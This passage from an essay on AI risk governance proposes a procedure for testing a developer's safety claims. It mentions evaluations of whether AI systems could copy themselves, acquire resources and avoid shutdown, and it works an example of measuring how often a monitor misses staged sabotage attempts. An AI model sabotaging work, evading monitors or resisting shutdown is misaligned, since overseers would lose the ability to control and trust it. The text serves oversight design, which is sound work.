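The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the groups expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point.

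The institute did learn that the two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen over the longer term and how much evidence someone needs before believing in an unprecedented disaster. They understood each other's arguments reasonably well and did not differ greatly about the next few years. They were also much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, to which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the worried group 40 per cent.

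A dispute over a risk report should be easier to settle, because it is mostly about particular models and safeguards that people can test this month. But if the two sides mainly disagree about who has to prove what, more discussion may not help. Someone with authority then has to set the standard of proof.

### A procedure for challenging a safety prediction

INWAP works partly because it has no winner and no loser, whereas Team B was set up as a contest. A developer and its assessors could keep the cooperation and still force disagreements into the open by taking these steps:

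1. **Written claims.** The developer writes each claim so that it could turn out to be false, with a probability where possible. "The monitor catches at least 98 per cent of sabotage attempts of this kind" gives a reviewer something to test, but "monitoring is robust" does not.
2. **Separate first judgements.** Each assessor records its first estimate before any discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute could tell how little its participants had moved only because it had their earlier forecasts.
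3. **Agreed tests.** The two sides look for a test on which they expect different results, and write down beforehand what each result would mean.
4. **A required reply.** The developer answers every serious objection in writing by a fixed date, either accepting it or explaining why not. OpenAI did some of this when it gave reasons for declining three recommendations on gpt-oss.
5. **A named person who decides.** One senior person at the developer receives the claims, the test results and any remaining disagreement, then signs a decision that states which arguments persuaded them.

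Suppose the developer thinks its monitor misses 2 per cent of sabotage attempts, and an assessor thinks it misses 30 per cent. Before testing, they agree on 50 staged attempts that both consider realistic, and on a dividing line of five misses. If the developer is right, the chance of five or more misses is about 1 in 300. If the assessor is right, the chance of four or fewer is about 1 in 6,000. The test would almost certainly show which of these two estimates was wrong, at least for attempts like the staged ones. Without the agreement, a developer that saw 12 misses could complain afterwards that the attempts were unrealistic, and an assessor that saw none could say they were too easy to catch.

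The person who decides should be someone who did not write the risk report and whose bonus does not depend on the release date. They also need the authority to delay a release, because a manager who can only pass the disagreement upwards cannot settle it. Where a law gives a regulator that authority, an official could take the role for the most dangerous models. The assessors should not take the role, because they would have their own decision to defend the next time they reviewed the model.
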